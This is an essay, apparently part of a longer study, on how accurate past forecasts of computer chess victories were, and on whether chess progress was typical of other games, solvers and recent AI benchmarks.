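| 1982 | Valvo | About ten years | 1992 | 1997 | 5 too early |
| 1982 | The Spracklens | Fifteen years | 1997 | 1997 | None |
| 1982 | Ken Thompson | More than twenty years to beat all comers | After 2002 | 1997 or later | At least 5 too late, or none |
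| 1984 | Levy | Tournament win over a grandmaster by 1994 | By 1994 | 1988 | None |
| 1986 | Levy | Straight line through ratings | 1994 | 1997 | 3 too early |
| 1988 | Kasparov | No grandmaster loses before 2000 | 2000 or later | 1988 | At least 11 too late |
| 1989 | Kasparov | He will never lose to a machine | Never | 1997 | No finite error |
| 1989 | Berliner | Within three or four years | 1992–93 | 1997 | 4–5 too early |
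| 1989 | Hsu | 1994 | 1994 | 1997 | 3 too early |
| 1989 | Levy | 2014 | 2014 | 1997 | 17 too late |
| 1990 | Adams | Within four years | 1994 | 1997 | 3 too early |
| 1990 | Hsu's team | Perhaps as soon as 1992 | 1992 | 1997 | 5 too early |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 1997 | 13–23 too late |

Every forecast from the 1950s and 1960s that gave a date was too early, by 11 to 30 years. From 1973 on, some forecasts were too early and others too late. Part of this change is due to when the forecasts were made. A forecast made in 1990 could be at most seven years too early, while one made in 1957 could be forty years too early, and either could be too late by any amount.

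Dividing the actual wait by the expected one removes that effect. Simon and Newell expected to wait ten years, and the wait was almost forty, about four times as long. In October 1990, Hsu's team expected to wait about two years, and the wait was six and a half, more than three times as long. By this measure, Hsu's team, which eventually built the winning machine, was nearly as overoptimistic as Simon and Newell.

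Small errors in the table mean little, because the outcome of a match against the champion stays uncertain for several years while a steadily improving machine catches up. Even someone who knew both ratings exactly could easily have been two years off in predicting the first win. Steven Edwards, a computer engineer who had won $50 by betting that a program would reach 2400 by the end of 1990, bet the $50 again on a machine reaching the champion's level by the end of 1995. He lost that bet by 17 months, which is very little evidence of poor judgment.

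### Trend lines and judgments about ideas

Levy's forecasts of 1986 and 1989 are the best comparison of methods because the same person made both. The date from his trend line was three years too early, and his personal estimate was 17 years too late.

Hyatt's estimate also became less accurate after he thought harder about chess. In 1989 he had predicted 2000. By 1993 he had spent a couple of years on a single evaluation problem, the isolated passed pawn, which wins some games and is lost in others. A person can often tell which will happen, but his program could not search far enough to find out. He told the newsgroup that the solution was farther away than most people had thought, and moved his date to 2010–2020. Phelps and Whitley include his example of a game two weeks earlier, in which Cray Blitz tied up its pieces defending such a pawn and barely drew.

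Forecasts based on conceptual progress erred in both directions. Hyatt correctly identified the chess knowledge that machines lacked, and Deep Blue's team spent much of the year before the rematch working on knowledge of this sort. But he overestimated how much of it a machine with a deep enough search needed to win. Levy made the same mistake in 1973. Simon and Newell seem to have made the opposite mistake by taking their promising new program as a sign that the rest would follow quickly.

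Thompson estimated that searching 12 or 13 plies would give world-class play. Belle searched eight, so it needed four or five more, which by Hsu's rule means 1,000 to 5,600 times the speed. The number of positions searched per second grew by about 83 percent a year from Mac Hack in 1967 to Belle in 1983. At that rate, a machine that fast would have arrived between 1994 and 1997. Thompson apparently expected a much longer wait, though he had a harder test in mind and was recalling the calculation more than twenty years later.

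Extending a straight line through past ratings would have worked nearly as well in 1978. Mac Hack was rated 1529 in 1968 and Chess 4.7 was rated 2030 in 1978, a gain of 50 points a year. Bobby Fischer was rated 2780 when he stopped playing in 1972, a level programs would reach in 1993 at that rate.

A line drawn in 1974, however, would have been useless. Levy put the best programs of that year just above 1600. A line from Mac Hack's 1400 in 1967 to 1600 in 1974 reaches Fischer's level in 2015, and a line from 1529 in 1968 to the same point reaches it in the 2070s. Levy's pessimism in 1973 was therefore a fair reading of the ratings as well as the ideas. Extrapolation did better than judgment only once the data included the gains that followed the move to full-width search and faster computers. In 1957, no program had a rating, so extrapolation was impossible.

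### Forecasts that nobody remembers

Most of these forecasts are remembered because someone found them striking. Armstrong and his colleagues wrote their case study for a paper on "famous AI predictions", and a prediction can become famous by being badly wrong. A list of remembered forecasts may therefore make experts look worse at forecasting than they were.

Levy and Newborn's 1991 book has a better sample, published before anyone knew the answer. It gives estimates from 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton. Phelps and Whitley report a median of about 2000 and a mean of 2005, leaving out those who said never. Larry Kaufman said 1995, while David Cahlander said never. The median was three years too late and matched the most common view at the 1982 tournament. People tend to choose round numbers like 2000 when they are unsure, which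 makes the agreement less impressive.

The newsgroup discussion of March 1993 is a smaller and less expert sample. Eight people predicted when a computer would beat the world champion in a match or play at champion level, and their answers ranged from early 1994 to never. The median fell between 2003 and 2008, so the group was less accurate than the experts of 1989, despite writing only four years before the 1997 match. Don Wedding correctly predicted 1996 for the first win in a single game, but 2020 for a match. Paul Rubin doubted that a match would ever take place, because a champion who had lost one game to a machine that kept improving would have no reason to play it again.

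These samples suggest that informed forecasts in the 1980s were much more accurate than Simon and Newell's would lead one to expect, though their dates were a little too late. The size of the error depends on IBM's decision to fund a special machine, which few of the respondents could have foreseen. No program on the SSDF list passed Deep Blue's performance rating until 2006. If no company had paid for a special machine, the first match win might well have come from a PC program at about that time, and the Edmonton mean of 2005 would have been nearly exact.

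## Chess compared with other tasks before deep learning

Programs caught up with the best human players in several board games during the 1990s. A checkers program took a world title in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and an Othello program beat that game's champion later in 1997. If chess progressed at an ordinary pace, other games and other kinds of software should have improved at a similar pace. The comparison is rough because few of them have records as long or as clear as those for chess.

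### Checkers, Othello and backgammon

Press reports wrongly claimed that Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1955–65 had solved the game. This gave the impression that checkers was no longer of scientific interest, and most researchers turned to chess. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on a new checkers program, Chinook, in 1989. A year later, Chinook went unbeaten in the US championship and finished second to the world champion, Marion Tinsley.

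Tinsley had lost only five games since 1950. He beat the checkers program Chinook in August 1992 with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. For the rematch in August 1994, Schaeffer's group had a computer about ten times as powerful, and Chinook searched at least two plies deeper than its earlier average of 19. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of ill health and gave up the title. In *World Checkers Champion*, Schaeffer (2019) calls Chinook the first program to win a human world championship in any game. The title was a separate championship for man against machine. The checkers federations had created it because they didn't want a computer playing for the human championship.

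Chinook's match scores against Tinsley hardly show its improvement. Tinsley scored 7½ out of 14 in an exhibition in December 1990 and 20½ out of 39 in 1992, equivalent to Elo leads of 25 and 18 points. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Strong checkers players draw most of their games, so even a large improvement changes the score only slightly.

By 1994 the group was gaining little from deeper search and more from added knowledge. Chinook had perfect values for 148 billion endgame positions, up from 40 billion in 1992, and an opening book 12 times as large. A new table of tactical patterns and a few simpler additions removed about three-quarters of its major evaluation errors.

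Checkers programs reached the top only three years before chess programs, even though checkers has about 10^20 positions and Shannon estimated 10^43 for chess. If progress had depended on computing power alone, the gap should have been decades. It was probably so short because so few people worked on checkers between Samuel and Schaeffer.

In 1997, according to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the Othello world champion, Takeshi Murakami. It won all six games. An equal opponent would do that once in 64 matches, so the program had probably passed the champion some time before the match. One match isn't enough to measure the rate of progress. Buro had a computer fit the weights in Logistello's evaluation function to a large collection of positions. Schaeffer's group also tried automatic methods for checkers, but these didn't work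 as well as tuning by hand.

Backgammon dice can produce 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal plays, so a search must consider about 400 possibilities at every ply. This makes deep search impractical, and a program depends on how well it evaluates positions. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon around a neural network that estimated each side's chances and learned by playing against itself. After each move, the program adjusted its estimate for the previous position toward its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted its last estimate toward the actual result.

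The first version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon, from around 1991, lost 13 points over 51 games to leading players. A version from about two years later, trained on 1.5 million games, lost one point over 40. Dice make such short series unreliable as a measure of skill, but experts also studied the program's play and changed some of their own opening moves as a result. Its progress looks much more like a jump than anything in chess, and it came mainly from a new way of learning. An earlier milestone in backgammon was misleading. In 1979 a program by Hans Berliner, who later built Hitech, beat the world champion 7–1, but Berliner judged afterwards that the dice had favored it.

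### Go

Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player must place on the board before play starts to make the game even. Amateur grades are roughly one stone apart. Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades up to 2013.

The yearly results were less steady than that average implies. Until 2000, the Ing Cup offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a given handicap. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and it once stayed the same for three years. But the organizers lowered the handicap in steps of two stones, so even steady progress would have looked uneven. Later ratings from the KGS online server are better evidence. One leading program, Zen, gained close to one grade a year there from 2009 to 2013.

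The earlier part of the 30-year trend relies heavily on estimates by people in the field. David Fotland, who wrote a prize-winning program, warned that these estimates were poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

Computing power helped in Go about as much as in chess. Grace reports that doubling it added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less at higher speeds. She thought hardware could account for about half of the progress in Go. Many Go programs of that time used Monte Carlo search, which plays out thousands of quick games from a position to see which moves tend to win.

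In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) put the best Go program twenty levels behind the human champion and the best chess program only three behind Kasparov. If a level meant one stone, Go programs gaining one stone a year would have caught up in 2009. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) wrote that they still played like advanced amateurs in 2011. Go programs reached the level of the best human players only in 2016, with AlphaGo, which used deep neural networks.

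### Logic, optimization and factoring

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Engineers use such solvers to check circuit designs, among other things. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that organizers had used in consecutive solving competitions between 2007 and 2011. After two years, solvers needed on average 35 percent less time, or 19 percent less per year. (Her summary gives 5 to 15 percent a year, which is lower than most of her own tables imply.)

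Gains varied widely around that average. Some problems took almost as long as before, others took a tiny fraction of the earlier time, and a few took longer. The annual gain was 13 percent in the first two-year interval and 36 percent in the second. The competition changed its computers in 2011, but Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference. The annual gain was 24 percent for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds and 9 percent for those that had taken under a second.

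Integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. Grace reports a test of versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, released from 1991 to 2007. On 1,852 real problems, apparently all run on the same hardware, speed roughly doubled every year, for a total speedup factor in the tens of thousands. Progress was uneven, with some versions bringing more than five times as much improvement as others. The biggest gain came in the late 1990s, when the developers implemented a backlog of methods that mathematicians had already published.

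In the related field of linear programming, better algorithms brought a 3,300-fold speedup by 2004, while hardware brought a 1,600-fold speedup. The algorithms then improved little until 2011.

The record for factoring large numbers rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 220 by 2010, a fairly steady 5.5 digits a year. Mathematicians found better methods, but the computation used to set a record also grew about 10,000-fold after 1990. Record attempts had no limit on time or money, so the trend partly reflects how much people were willing to spend.

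| Task | Period | Rate or milestone | Pattern | Main drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1968–1997 | About 50 Elo a year | Steady | Faster hardware, better programs |
| Checkers | 1989–1994 | New program to world title in five years | Too few results to tell | Endgame and opening databases, search |
| Othello | 1997 | 6–0 against the champion | One match only | Search, fitted evaluation |
| Backgammon | About 1991–1993 | From losing 13 points in 51 games to one in 40 | Probably a jump | Learning from self-play |
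| Go | 1980s–2013 | About one stone a year | Steady over several years, uneven between years | Hardware, Monte Carlo search |
| SAT solvers | 2007–2011 | 19 percent less time a year | Very uneven between problems | Better algorithms |
| Integer programming | 1991–2007 | Speed doubled yearly | Uneven between versions | Better algorithms |
| Factoring | 1970s–2010 | 5.5 digits a year | Steady | Better methods, more computing |

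### Was chess typical?

One reason to treat chess as typical is that its ratings rose by similar amounts for decades, without a jump equal to ten years of progress. Progress in Go and factoring was about as steady when measured over several years. Grace found that, on average across the domains she studied, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total improvement. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats that estimate with low confidence, along with her finding that algorithms improved in fairly small steps. It also notes that progress in machine learning had sped up since 2013.

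Growth in computing power is also a plausible common cause. Thompson and colleagues found that it explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. Chips improved exponentially in those decades, so any task of this kind would have shown a fairly straight line. The earlier objection to their chess figure applies here too, since anything else that rose over the same years would also fit the line.

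Whether progress looks steady depends partly on the units. Grace notes that when a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises linearly. Progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure. Exponential growth in computing can look like steady progress when measured in stones, digits or Elo points.

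A more serious objection is that people study chess because its record is long. When Christiano proposed his engine experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he said that chess was not the most relevant domain for future AI, but that it had an unusually long history and unusually clear measures. If programs had gone from beginner to champion in two years, nobody would use chess to study long trends. A study that requires forty years of data will include only tasks that took a long time. Backgammon, where TD-Gammon approached the best players within a few years, has no comparable record.

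Grace's other domains have a similar problem. In an online discussion of her report, one commenter thought she had picked them largely because their data were the easiest to get. Choosing domains that are easy to measure can also bias the result toward fast progress, because, as Grace notes, people may improve what they can measure faster than vaguer qualities, especially when the measure guides their work. Chess had ratings, tournaments and prizes, so its programs may have improved faster than software for an equally hard skill that nobody scored.

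To address the selection problem, she gives more weight to problems that people singled out early than to those they picked after seeing progress. SAT solving shows how much the choice of problems matters. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, collected examples to illustrate its rapid progress. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement. On the competition problems, which the organizers had chosen without knowing how much solvers would improve, the improvement was 19 percent a year.

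Chess passes this test well. Shannon proposed it in 1949, and programs were playing in rated tournaments by 1967, before anyone could know how fast they would improve. But this answers only part of the objection, because Shannon wanted a problem that was "neither so simple as to be trivial nor too difficult for satisfactory solution", and a problem chosen that way is likely to take a while to solve. Later researchers also picked chess from among the early problems because it had the longest series.

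Progress was also slow in the other games that programmers took up early. Checkers took about 39 years from Samuel's program to Chinook's title, and Go took nearly fifty from the first programs of the late 1960s to AlphaGo. This gives some support for using chess as a guide to hard problems chosen in advance, but two games are a tiny sample, and much of the delay in checkers came from neglect.

### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

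In the mid-1960s the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists had learned a great deal from *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, because it breeds in two weeks and thousands fit in a bottle. The comparison implied that chess was also easy to study and would teach researchers something that applied elsewhere. McCarthy recalled that Kronrod may have been defending his use of scarce computer time against physicists who thought a chess match was a waste of it.

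Chess was convenient for researchers. Ensmenger points out that they could use its notation, published games and ratings, while people working on language or reasoning had no comparable way to demonstrate progress. L. Stephen Coles went further in *Computer Chess*, an article in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, and suggested chess as a general yardstick for how far AI still was from its goals. That would work only if progress in chess went along with progress in other skills.

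McCarthy didn't think the field had made proper use of chess as its fruit fly. In his 1989 talk he divided computer-chess people into sportsmen and businessmen, neither of whom had much reason to publish how they got their results. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published a month after Deep Blue's victory, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

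McCarthy named three things human chess players do that machines would need to do for harder problems. Players consider only promising moves, recognize that a move that failed in one position will fail in a similar one, and divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, to think about each separately. Early programs did the first two, but later ones dropped them because raw speed won more games. He suggested imagining chess on a board 32 squares wide. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but the programs of the time could not search it deeply.

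Berliner's 1974 thesis used an endgame to argue that programs needed an overall strategy, because a five-ply search would choose the wrong move. A person sees that White's king can walk around the pawns and capture one from behind, while Black's king has to stay close to another pawn to stop it from becoming a queen. In 1989 McCarthy asked several teams at the world computer championship to try the position. All their programs found the right move in 3 to 20 seconds, but they did it by searching, and nobody had yet learned how to give a program an overall strategy.

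His complaint about selective search was somewhat overstated. Many programs of the 1980s searched selectively below the first few plies, and he later added a footnote saying that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its tree. To redirect the field, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical machines. McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, had already called for new kinds of contest.

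### What carried over from Deep Blue

McDermott (1997) wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that after the 1997 match many people were quick to say the result had no bearing on the future of artificial intelligence. Some of Deep Blue's methods worked in other games. The checkers program Chinook also ran alpha-beta search on many processors at once, extended interesting lines and cut short poor ones. But programmers had shared most of these techniques for years, so Deep Blue drew on existing ideas more than it contributed new ones.

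The specialized parts were much less useful for other tasks. A circuit that finds the least valuable piece able to capture a queen and Joel Benjamin's advice about rooks have no use outside chess. The search itself needs a game in which players take turns, see the whole position and have few enough moves to examine, and in which a quick formula can evaluate the resulting positions.

Go has far more possible moves than chess and lacks a quick formula for scoring positions. An empty Go board has 361 possible moves. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search needs about 19 times as much work (the square root of 361) for each extra ply. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore adds a little over two plies in Go, compared with about four in chess. McCarthy also thought that Go programs needed to divide the board into parts, an ability that chess programmers had been able to ignore.

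Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory and drew effort away from more general methods. He also says that IBM never revealed enough about how Deep Blue worked to satisfy researchers. This second claim seems too harsh, since Hsu described the move generator, evaluation and search on Deep Blue's chip in some detail in 1999. The main problem was that other fields had little use for what he described.

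A better SAT solver can improve work in several fields at once, because programmers can translate many other problems into logical formulas, whereas a better chess machine is mostly useful for chess. A commenter in the discussion of Grace's report recalled that people working on automated planning once got about tenfold speedups by handing their problems to SAT solvers. Specialized planning programs caught up within a year.

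### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Some recent tests of AI systems have gone from almost no success to near their maximum within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that this model scored 62.7 percent on its standard setup and 99.9 percent on one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context. The Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, has risen more evenly. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch gives top scores of 142.3 for December 2024, 150 for August 2025 and 167 for September 2026, or about 12 and then 16 points a year. Neither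 measure converts into Elo points a year, because Elo ratings come from games between opponents and these scores come from test questions. A percentage also has a floor and a ceiling. If the puzzles are about equally hard, a steadily improving system will start solving most of them at nearly the same time, much as a steadily improving chess machine soon goes from losing matches to winning them. Epoch's index avoids the ceiling of any one test, but a ten-point lead on it doesn't predict how often one system would beat another.
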